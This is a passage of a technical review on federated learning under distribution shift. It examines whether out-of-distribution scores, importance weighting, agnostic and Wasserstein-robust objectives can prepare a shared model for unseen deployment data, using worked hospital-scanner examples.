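# Distribution shift in federated learning: how far out-of-distribution detection protects a shared model

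## Client data, deployment data and what a detector measures

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Hospitals can build a shared tumour detector while each keeps its scans on its own computers, and a phone maker can improve its keyboard without collecting what people type. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a single global model. Researchers at Google introduced the name and the basic method in 2016.

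The finished model is then used on data that no client had. Accuracy often drops when a hospital replaces its scanner or a clinic abroad adopts the model. Engineers who hold all their training data in one place can compare its sources to look for what they have in common, but federated clients can each access only their own data. *Federated Domain Generalization*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), gives this as a reason why conventional methods for handling new conditions do not transfer to federated learning.

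One proposed remedy uses out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a family of techniques that give each input a score meant to measure how much it differs from the training data. If these scores can identify unusual samples or clients during training, the training procedure can give those samples or clients more or less weight to try to make the model handle unfamiliar data better. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether this works and how it affects accuracy on ordinary data.

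### One round of federated training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described federated averaging (FedAvg), which is still the standard procedure, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

1. Broadcast: the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of parameters, w_t.
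2. Local training: each chosen client k takes small batches of its own examples, works out which change in the parameters would lower the error on each batch, and makes a small step in that direction. It usually goes through its data several times.
3. Upload: the client returns its new parameters, w_{t+1}^k. The examples themselves stay where they are.
4. Weighted average: the server combines the returned models into the next global model.

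With every client taking part, the update in the last step is

w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_{t+1}^k

where n_k is the number of examples client k holds and n is the total. The fraction n_k / n is the client's aggregation weight. Three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The quantity that FedAvg tries to make small is

f(w) = Σ_k (n_k / n) F_k(w), with F_k(w) = (1 / n_k) Σ_i ℓ(x_i, y_i; w)

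Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's prediction is for one input x_i with label y_i, and the inner sum runs over the examples of client k. The n_k cancels, leaving the average loss over all n examples. FedAvg therefore has the same objective as ordinary training on pooled data, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in which every example counts equally, whichever client holds it.

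If every client takes exactly one step on all of its data, the averaged model is the same as after one step on the pooled data, as McMahan and colleagues show. They let clients take many steps between averages because communication is the main bottleneck, and in their experiments this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. However, the extra steps cause client drift, in which each local model moves towards whatever suits its own client, and the average of these models may not suit the pool. Ten years on, *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) describes the question of how much this matters as not fully settled. It notes that some studies record dramatic losses of accuracy when clients differ strongly, while others prove that FedAvg still converges on such data under certain assumptions.

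### Clients that differ, and deployment that differs

Client drift comes from differences among the clients. Deployment data can also differ from everything the clients hold. The literature often calls both heterogeneity. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, distinguish the two with the example of a hospital network. Equipment varies between hospitals, so the clients differ from one another. The model should also work when a hospital changes its equipment or when a hospital that had no part in training joins the network. In both cases, the deployment data differs from the training data.

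Both fit into one piece of notation. A domain is a source of data with its own look or conditions, for instance one type of scanner. If p_d is the distribution of images and labels that domain d produces, client c holds a mixture:

p_c(x, y) = Σ_d w_{c,d} p_d(x, y)

w_{c,d} is the share of domain d in client c's data. Suppose the three hospitals above use scanner types A, B and C. The largest takes 90% of its images on A and 10% on B, the middle one uses only B, and the smallest splits its images evenly between B and C. The 10,000 pooled training images are then 54% A, 41% B and 5% C. A fourth hospital adopts the model and uses scanner D, whose share is zero at every client.

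Either difference can occur without the other. The three hospitals differ sharply, but if the model serves only those three, in the same proportions, its deployment data matches the pool and drift is the only problem. Shuffling the 10,000 images and giving every client the same 54/41/5 mixture would mostly remove drift, but scanner D would be just as unfamiliar. An experiment that makes clients differ and then tests on data resembling the pool measures how well a method handles drift, but gives no direct evidence about the fourth hospital.

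### Four kinds of shift

"Different" can itself mean several things.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | Clients hold different proportions of the same classes | Half of a cancer centre's images show a tumour; at a screening clinic one in a hundred does |
| Covariate shift | The inputs change, while the relation between input and label stays the same | A new scanner produces darker images, and a tumour is still a tumour |
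| Semantic shift | Inputs belong to classes that the model was never trained on | A model that separates pneumonia from healthy lungs receives a case of tuberculosis |
| Subpopulation shift | Deployment contains the same groups as training, in different proportions | Scanner C supplies 5% of the training images and half of those at a clinic that adopts the model |

Bai and colleagues note that earlier federated work mostly represented heterogeneity as label skew, a difference among clients in their mix of classes. Researchers can easily simulate label skew, without modelling differences in scanners or patients, by dividing the classes of a standard image collection unevenly among clients. They typically use a Dirichlet distribution, with a single parameter that adjusts the split from near-identical clients to clients that each hold almost nothing but one class.

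A model should classify inputs with covariate shift correctly and decline to classify those with semantic shift. A darker image still belongs to one of the classes the model knows, but the tuberculosis scan does not. In *FOOGD*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to federated learning by dividing each client's data into familiar, covariate-shifted and semantic-shifted parts. They score the model on correct labels for the first two and on detection for the last. A method can improve one of these scores without improving the other.

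The WILDS benchmark, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, is the standard reference for subpopulation shift and new domains. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the training and test data as mixtures of domains in different proportions. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training. In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a scanner with only five images in the training pool counts as a training domain even though it is practically absent.

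### Two scores from the same outputs

An OOD score has to come from something the model already computes. Given an input x, a classifier with K classes produces K numbers, the logits f_1 to f_K, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all K results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one.

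Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max_j e^{f_j} / Σ_i e^{f_i}

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the denominator alone:

energy score(x) = log Σ_i e^{f_i}

A high value of either score indicates a familiar input. Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and then flip the sign for detection. The formula above is the flipped version, at the usual temperature of 1. Two sets of logits for a three-class problem show the arithmetic.

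| Logits | e to the power of each | Sum | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 54.60, 2.72, 1.00 | 58.32 | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| (1.2, 1, 0.9) | 3.32, 2.72, 2.46 | 8.50 | 0.39 | 2.14 |

With three classes the MSP cannot fall below one third, so 0.39 is close to the lowest possible confidence. Real data also tends to show this contrast between peaked and flat logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar inputs have a higher top logit and lower remaining ones, while the logits of unfamiliar inputs are flatter.

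Both scores give the same ranking in this example, but they can disagree. Adding 10 to each logit in the first row leaves the MSP at 0.94, because only the gaps between logits affect it, but raises the energy score to 14.07. Liu and colleagues describe a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that gave an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They explain that the logarithm of the MSP equals the top logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes part of the signal.

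### How to grade a detector

Detectors need a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, and the usual one is the AUROC. This is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a more useful interpretation of it, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose familiar inputs are the positives, and three of them score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, while two unfamiliar inputs score 0.7 and 0.4. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

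AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are badly off. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when a single threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same two detectors differently. On the house-number images, replacing the MSP with the energy score improved the FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened the AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Even with the energy score, more than a third of the unfamiliar images passed at that threshold.

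Neither grade shows what the score responds to. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores built on logits measure uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A cat-and-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the aeroplane has whatever feature the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs. Scores based on a network's internal features have the same problem. In one of their experiments, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had to flag dogs. A feature-distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above guessing, because the network's training had not required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat. According to *CORE* (2026), logit scores miss any unfamiliar input that produces confident logits. Despite its criticism of these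 methods, the 2025 paper reports that the MSP remains competitive with far more elaborate ones.

### Why a training sample can look unusual

The designers of these scores meant them for a finished model and new inputs. Applying them during training changes their meaning, because every sample is then training data by definition. A low score says only that the current model is unsure about it, and there are at least four reasons why it might be:

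- the sample is rare, like the 500 images from scanner C among 10,000;
- it is hard, like an early melanoma that resembles a harmless mole;
- its label is wrong;
- the model has not learned it yet, which in the first round is true of everything.

Rare samples and mislabeled samples need different treatment. Giving more weight to a rare sample may help the model handle similar ones, but doing so for a mislabeled sample trains it on an error.

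Mislabelled images are difficult to tell from hard, correctly labelled ones even with full access to the data. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted labels on photographs of skin lesions and retinas, then tracked the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. Early in training, correctly and wrongly labelled images had similar entropy. Later, entropy fell for most correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but a hard, correctly labelled mole had nearly the same entropy curve as a mislabelled one. The two differed in whether the model's prediction agreed with the given label throughout training, information that neither the MSP nor the energy score contains.

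The loss uses the label, so it reacts more strongly to labelling errors. For the earlier logits (4, 1, 0), the loss is 0.07 if the label is the first class and 3.07 if an annotator wrongly entered the second. The MSP is 0.94 in both cases. The flat logits (1.2, 1, 0.9) with a correct first-class label give a loss of 0.94. Any rule that favours high loss would therefore rank the mislabelled sample well above the correctly labelled but uncertain one.

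*Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) added random label errors to 10% of the samples in three image collections and found that the high-loss points were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones. Training on those points did much worse than training on randomly chosen samples. The full paper, *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), adds that high-loss points are also often less relevant to the task, and instead selects points that are learnable, worth learning and not yet learnt. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) finds that methods that give high-loss examples more weight degrade on noisy data, and that a usable measure of difficulty has to separate noise from other kinds of hard example. This is a problem for federated learning because the server cannot inspect a client's data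 to see which kind it has.

### Three uses of a score

Any quantity that marks samples or clients as unusual during training, such as an OOD score or a high loss, can serve as a shift signal. The signal can enter the system at three places.

A detector's score can set sample weights inside a client. The client then minimises (1 / n_k) Σ_i v_i ℓ_i, where v_i is the weight of sample i; in ERM every v_i is 1. The score can also set aggregation weights at the server, where a_k replaces n_k / n in the average. For this, the client sends one extra summary figure, such as its mean score, and no raw data. After training, the system can use the score to choose which inputs to answer. It accepts an input if the score exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise hands it to a person. Liu and colleagues choose τ from familiar data alone, so that a high fraction of it passes.

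These uses fail in different ways. A bad sample weight can make the model learn noise. A bad aggregation weight can suppress updates from the only hospital with a rare scanner, or amplify updates from one with poor labels. Rejecting inputs leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot make predictions more accurate, though it can keep some wrong ones from reaching a patient. Designers also choose whether unfamiliar data gets more or less weight, and one method can do both. *Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives unfamiliar samples more weight within a client but gives clients with high average confidence more weight at the server.

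### What counts as an improvement

A single accuracy figure is not enough to tell whether a method works, because the uses differ. Clean accuracy is accuracy on uncorrupted test data from the same distribution as the pooled training data. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different distribution, such as corrupted images or scans from the fourth hospital. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group or domain where the model performs worst.

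Suppose the hospital model is right on 95% of images from scanner A, 93% from B and 60% from C. Its clean accuracy, weighted by each scanner's share of the pool, is 92.4%, which almost completely hides the failure on C. In 2020, Koh and colleagues found a similar gap in a real dataset. A standard model for detecting toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but 56.0% of the time on the demographic group where it did worst.

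Camelyon17, a dataset of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, shows the drop in accuracy on a new domain. The model's task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital left out of training. The standard deviations across repeated runs of the same method were 5.2 and 6.4 percentage points respectively, so a two-point gain on a single run is weak evidence that a method is better.

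Part of a drop like this may come from harder images at the new hospital rather than from shift, and the Camelyon17 comparison doesn't control for that. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. In a task of finding wheat heads in field photographs, they compared a model trained without images from the test regions (49.6%) with one whose training set included some (63.3%). Both models were tested on the same kind of fields, so the 13.7-point difference reflects the missing regions rather than, say, denser wheat.

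When a dataset has only a handful of domains, the choice of which to leave out can decide the result. The leave-one-domain-out test removes that choice by holding out each domain in turn. With scanners A to D, a researcher trains on A, B and C and tests on D, then repeats the process until each scanner has been held out once. The mean of the four results is the average shifted accuracy, and the lowest is the worst case. The held-out domain must also stay out of every tuning decision, such as how strongly to weight unusual samples, because tuning on it lets it influence training. Koh and colleagues tune such settings on a separate validation set, whose shift is similar to the test set's but not the same.

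## Theory: which deployment data reweighting can prepare a model for

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, but it adds no examples. Theory gives the exact correct weights for some kinds of deployment data, but for others, such as images from the fourth hospital's scanner D, no weights are correct unless the new data resembles the training data in some further way.

### Importance weighting

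The basic result dates from 2000 and is known as importance weighting. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive it in a few lines. Let p_train(x) be the density of inputs in the training pool, meaning how common inputs like x are there, and let p_deploy(x) be the density in deployment. Each training example gets the sample weight

v(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

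so an input that is twice as common in deployment as in training counts double. The expected weighted loss on the training data is then

E_train[v(x) ℓ(x, y)]
= ∫∫ [p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)] ℓ(x, y) p_train(x) p(y|x) dx dy
= ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p_deploy(x) p(y|x) dx dy
= E_deploy[ℓ(x, y)]

The training density cancels, leaving the loss in deployment. Engineers can therefore train for deployment without labelled deployment data, as long as they have enough unlabelled inputs to estimate the ratio.

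The cancellation depends on two conditions. First, the relation between input and label, p(y|x), must be the same in training and deployment, as it is under covariate shift. Second, the training data must cover the deployment data, meaning that p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_deploy(x) is.

Suppose a network has only two domains, A and B, whose images look different enough to tell apart. Of 1,000 training images, 900 come from A and 100 from B, but deployment images come equally from both. The weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for images from A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for images from B. If a model's average loss is 0.2 on A and 1.0 on B, its ordinary training loss is 0.28. Its weighted training loss is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 1.0 = 0.6, which is also its average loss in deployment.

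Now suppose 20% of the deployment images come from a domain C that is absent from training. For those images the ratio's denominator is zero, and there are no training images from C to reweight. The best available weights reproduce the A and B parts of deployment but don't limit the loss on images from C.

Even where the correct weights exist, they change the result only if the model must trade accuracy on A against accuracy on B. A model flexible enough to be right on both reaches the lowest possible loss under any positive weights. According to Kimura and Hino, importance weighting was useful mainly for models with a fixed, limited form in classical results, while *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) showed that more flexible models can also need it if they cannot represent the true relation. Deep networks can fit almost any training set,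 and weights often affect them less as training continues.

### What unequal weights cost

In the two-domain example, half of the weighted loss rests on 100 images. The effective sample size measures the resulting loss of precision:

ESS = (Σ_i v_i)² / Σ_i v_i²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,778, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360. An average over the 1,000 weighted images is roughly as noisy as an average over 360 images taken directly from deployment.

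The effective sample size (ESS) formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstructed its derivation and found that it relies on assumptions that fail even in toy examples. The formula uses only the weights, so the ESS can be high even when the samples miss part of the deployment data. With equal weights, the ESS is the full 1,000 even if every deployment image comes from domain C.

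A common compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1. The table applies this to the two-domain example.

| Exponent | Weight for A | Weight for B | B's share of the total weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 25% | 800 |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 360 |

An exponent of 0.5 recovers more than a third of the missing weight on B and gives up only a fifth of the effective sample. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best exponent depends on the severity of the shift, the noise in the data and other things that engineers do not know beforehand. Very large ratios also make predictions unreliable, with looser error bounds and higher variance, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) summarises. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026)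 points out that much of the theory avoids this case by assuming that the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

### Estimating the ratio across clients

In a federated network, no single party holds all the training and deployment inputs. In *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees*, Ramezani-Kebrya, Liu and colleagues (2023) have the server collect unlabelled deployment inputs, shuffle them and send them to all clients. Each client then estimates the ratio of the sum of all clients' deployment densities to its own training density. A second version shares no data. In strongly imbalanced settings on CIFAR-10, the method improved overall test accuracy by more than 16% over earlier federated methods.

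The coverage condition is stricter here than for pooled data, because Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues require every client's own training data to cover the deployment data. A hospital that uses only scanner B does not meet this condition if deployment includes scanner A, even if another client has thousands of images from A.

The estimation is easier when only the mix of classes changes (label shift). The distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), then stays fixed, and the ratio becomes p_deploy(y) / p_train(y), one number per class. These numbers can be estimated from a classifier's error rates and its predictions on deployment data. Suppose half of the training images show a tumour, and the classifier flags 90% of tumours and 10% of healthy scans. At a screening clinic it flags 10.8% of all scans. If q is the clinic's share of tumours, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.108, so q = 0.01.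 The weights are 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for tumour images and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for healthy ones.

*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends label-shift estimation to networks of up to 200 clients. Each client trains a classifier with an extra term that discourages overconfidence, applies it to unlabelled test data, and finds the class ratios that best fit the outputs. The client shares only those ratios. With the ratios as weights, the global model improved on earlier methods by up to 20% in imbalanced settings.

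The result depends heavily on p(x|y) staying fixed. If the clinic also has a new scanner on which the classifier flags 20% of healthy scans, the classifier flags 20.7% of all scans, and the same equation gives q = 0.13, thirteen times the true share. The theory is also less developed for continuous labels, such as tumour size, according to *Learning under Target Shift* (2026).

The same logic applies to whole clients. In *Who Trains Matters*, Morishita (2026) considers a population in which only some clients ever join the network, and only some of those take part in a given round. The server divides each client's update by its probability of being included. A type of clinic that joins with probability 0.2 and takes part in half of the rounds has an inclusion probability of 0.1, so the server multiplies its updates by ten. Clinics whose software is too old to join have probability zero, and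 no aggregation weight can represent them. Morishita also proves an error bound with a term that grows with the square of the error in the weights and does not shrink with further training rounds. Correcting the weights requires outside information about the clinics that never joined, such as census-like statistics.

### Why an OOD score is not this ratio

All of these methods use information about deployment, but an OOD score used as a shift signal during training is computed from only the training data and the current model. In the two-domain example, the correct weight for an image from B is 5 if B makes up half of the deployment data, 1 if it makes up 10% and 0.1 if it makes up 1%. The training data, and therefore the score, is the same in all three cases.

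The theory of detection leads to a similar conclusion. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a classical theorem on statistical tests to show that the best possible score for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is the ratio p_ood(x) / p_train(x). If p_ood is the deployment density, this ratio is the importance weight. However, *FLatS* (2023) shows that most distance-based detectors estimate only the training density and implicitly treat unfamiliar inputs as spread evenly over all possible inputs. Its example amounts to two bell curves centred on zero, with the unfamiliar data ten times more concentrated. An input at zero is the most typical of the training data, yet it is ten times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the training one. An input at 1 is rarer in the training data and almost impossible in the unfamiliar data. A detector that uses only training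 density therefore wrongly ranks the input at 1 as the more likely of the two to be unfamiliar.

A better model of the training data would not fix this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that writing the same images in different coordinates can change which of them have low density. A ratio of two densities does not change, because both change by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that successful methods work because they compare two datasets, and differ mainly in how they construct the second.

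The maximum softmax probability and the energy score are even further from the ratio, because they mostly reflect uncertainty about which known label fits. Weights built from them may help, but the importance-weighting proof gives no reason to expect that they will.

### Preparing for the worst mixture of clients

If the deployment mixture is unknown, the server can train for the least favourable one. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, replace FedAvg's fixed weights n_k / n with a maximum over all possible weights:

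min_w max_a Σ_k a_k F_k(w), with a_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k a_k = 1

F_k is client k's average loss, as before. Training alternates between changing the model to lower the weighted sum of these losses and changing the aggregation weights to raise it, which moves weight to clients with high loss. Because the sum is linear in the weights, the worst mixture always puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss. Loss is the shift signal here, so a client with many wrong labels can receive more weight just as one with a rare scanner can. Outlier-resistant objectives are designed to address this problem.

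A small example in the paper shows how the objective lowers the worst client loss but raises the average. Two clients hold equal amounts of data, and all inputs look the same. At the first client every label is class 1, and at the second the labels are split evenly between classes 0 and 1. Ordinary training gives class 1 a probability of 3/4, with a loss of 0.29 at the first client and 0.84 at the second. The agnostic solution gives class 1 a probability of 1/2, with a loss of 0.69 at both. The worst loss falls from 0.84 to 0.69, but the average rises from 0.56 to 0.69, and collecting more data does not remove either difference.

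Reweighting can raise the average loss on the training pool above ERM's but cannot lower it, because ERM minimizes that loss by definition. Accuracy on fresh clean data can still improve, for example if the weights happen to reduce overfitting or client drift, but the agnostic objective does not guarantee this.

Mohri and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every mixture of the clients' distributions. Its precision depends on skewness, their measure of how far the mixture is from the training proportions. For the half-and-half mixture of domains A and B, the skewness is 2.78, and dividing the 1,000 training images by 2.78 again gives an effective sample of 360. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes this link between effective sample size and the distance between two distributions. If deployment is all B, the skewness is 10 and the effective sample is the 100 images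 from B. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the bound becomes loose with thousands of phones that each hold a few hundred examples. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients into larger domains.

For deployment data outside the mixtures, the bound includes an added penalty of M × d. M is the largest possible loss, and d is the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest mixture, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions without overlap. If all deployment images come from the unseen domain C and look unlike anything in training, the penalty is 2M. The bound is then uninformative, because it only guarantees a loss below some number larger than 2M, and the loss can never exceed M. Agnostic training may still do well on C, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

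### Extending the guarantee to a ball around the data

Wasserstein-robust methods protect against distributions near the training data, including some that no mixture of clients can produce. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how far. In the version that squares distances, shifting every image by 0.1 units counts the same as shifting 1% of the images by a full unit, since √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. A ball of radius 0.1 around the training data contains both shifted distributions.

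Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*, minimise the worst loss over such a ball. Searching through all distributions is impossible, so they use an equivalent problem that each client can solve by itself. For every training example z, the client looks for a nearby example ζ that maximises

ℓ(ζ; w) − γ × (distance between ζ and z)²

and then trains on ζ. A smaller γ makes movement cheaper and corresponds to a larger ball. The method reaches beyond the clients' mixtures because it alters the examples, which reweighting never does.

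The protection depends on the radius of the ball. If the ball is too small, the method is close to ERM. If it is too large, training guards against many changes that will never occur, and the model's average performance suffers. The error bound contains a term 2Lρ, where ρ is the radius and L measures how quickly the loss changes with the input, so the guarantee weakens as the ball grows. Nobody can tell what radius would include scanner D without data from it. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to difficulty, because uniformly darker images can be far from the originals while the tumours in them remain easy to see.

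Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On clean data, it matched or slightly beat FedAvg after careful tuning of γ. When 80% of the clients had test images with small changes computed to mislead the model, it kept more than 50% accuracy on digits and nearly 45% on CIFAR-10, outperforming FedAvg and two methods that change only client weights. The method trains against this kind of change, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle images from a new scanner.

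Theory can set the radius when the aim is only to cover sampling error. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for a radius large enough to include a client's true distribution with a chosen probability. When the number of dimensions m is large enough, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), where N is the client's number of samples. Halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so in practice researchers tune the radius instead.

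A later paper by the same team, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026), explains that a single radius for the whole network is hard to choose because it must be large enough to cover plausible deployment data but small enough to avoid excessive caution. Both papers give each client its own ball and allow any mixture of them. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) also builds its objective from a mixture of client balls. But the guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove assumes that the true deployment distribution is a mixture of the clients' true distributions. The balls allow for having too few samples from known hospitals, but the theorem doesn't cover an unknown hospital unless its distribution happens to fall inside one of the balls.

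### When an unobserved cause shifts

Even full coverage is not enough if the relation between input and label changes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study a common reason for such a change, a hidden confounder. This is an unobserved cause U that influences both the input and the label. The relation that a model learns is

p(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x)

When U becomes more or less common, p(u|x) changes, and p(y|x) changes with it.

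Suppose past exposure to mining dust can cause both shadows on lung scans and tumours, and the hospitals do not record it. Shadows appear in 60% of exposed patients and 20% of others. Among patients with a shadow, 50% of the exposed and 10% of the others have a tumour. In the training region, a quarter of all patients are exposed, so half of the patients with a shadow are exposed and 30% of them have a tumour. In a mining region where three quarters of all patients are exposed, 46% of patients with a shadow have a tumour, even though the scans can look identical.

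No weight based on inputs alone, whether an OOD score or an exact density ratio, can correct this. A weight v(x) multiplies images that look the same by the same factor, with or without a tumour, so 30% of the weighted shadows still come with a tumour. A weight based on the loss also uses the label, so it can change the 30%, but without labels from the mining region the change may be in the wrong direction.

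A popular alternative is to learn invariant features, meaning those whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Reddy and colleagues prove that under hidden confounding these are not enough. When the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, and U affects both, they show that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The left side is the information the prediction Ŷ carries about the label. The first term on the right is the information the features φ(X) carry about the label within each environment E, such as one hospital or state. The second term is the part of the features' information that the prediction does not use. No term rewards features for being the same across environments, so the best strategy is to learn what holds in each one.

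In a simulation, the label rose with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed it falling. Two methods for learning stable relations also got the direction wrong, as did Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst-performing group and is a centralised relative of agnostic federated learning. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrected the direction, and adding measured variables that carry information about U helped further.

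Reddy and colleagues' results on real tabular data support the same conclusion. Averaged over several prediction tasks, an ordinary neural network reached 83.6% accuracy on familiar data and 73.3% on new environments, while Group DRO reached 78.4% and 72.3%. The averages cover five random settings per method, without tuning, which may have disadvantaged methods that are sensitive to their settings. The evidence that hidden confounding is the cause is weaker. They estimate how much the relation between inputs and labels varies across environments and report values of about 2 on seven of eight datasets, but this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for yes-or-no labels like these.

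Extra measurements have limits too. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) finds that a stand-in for an unobserved cause lowers the error while it remains reliable but raises it when the stand-in is badly disturbed. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) examines another problem, that several values of the hidden cause can produce the same measurements. One of the methods that Reddy and colleagues discuss also applies the coverage condition to the unmeasured variable U, so every value of U that occurs in deployment must have occurred in training.

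### The assumption that would let a score help

A training-time score could still help on a new domain if the features z that matter for the diagnosis already occur in the training data. For example, scanner D may produce images unlike any in the pool, but their low contrast may also occur in the few images from scanner C. The importance weight can then be defined over z instead of whole images, as p_deploy(z) / p_train(z), which is finite because the training data covers the features seen in deployment.

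An OOD score can approximate this weight only if the samples it marks as unusual share features with the new domain, those features relate to the label in the same way there, and ordinary training has neglected them. If the marked samples are mislabelled or unusual in some other way, giving them extra weight only reduces the effective sample size.

Giving unusual data less weight relies on the reverse assumption, that the new domain resembles the typical samples and the rest is mostly noise. The dual-weighting framework of Ling and colleagues relies on both assumptions, since it treats unusual samples and unusual clients in opposite ways.

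An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the resemblance can matter. They trained a linear classifier on two collections of digits and tested it on a third. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, while SVHN contains photographed house numbers. With USPS and SVHN as clients and MNIST as the new domain, switching from FedAvg's usual weights to equal client weights raised accuracy from 16.1% to 52.1%. With the two handwritten collections as clients and SVHN as the new domain, the same change raised accuracy only from 14.1% to 14.9%. Even the Wasserstein method reached just 16.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. All these figures are optimistic because they tuned every method on the target data. A linear classifier also has to compromise between its sources more than a deep network does.

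The hypothesis to test is therefore that weighting samples by a score raises shifted accuracy when the favoured samples share useful features with the held-out domain, and has little effect or does some harm when they do not. A suitable control is to shuffle the weights randomly among the samples. This keeps the effective sample size the same but removes any link between a sample's weight and its features, so any gain that remains after shuffling cannot come from detecting unusual data.

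## Centralised experiments: what sample weights change in a deep network

Sample weights affect a model when fitting some samples better means fitting others worse. A deep network can usually classify every training sample correctly, so this trade-off may never arise. Experiments on pooled data show what the weights do in that case, without the complication of client drift.

### Weights that matter early and then fade

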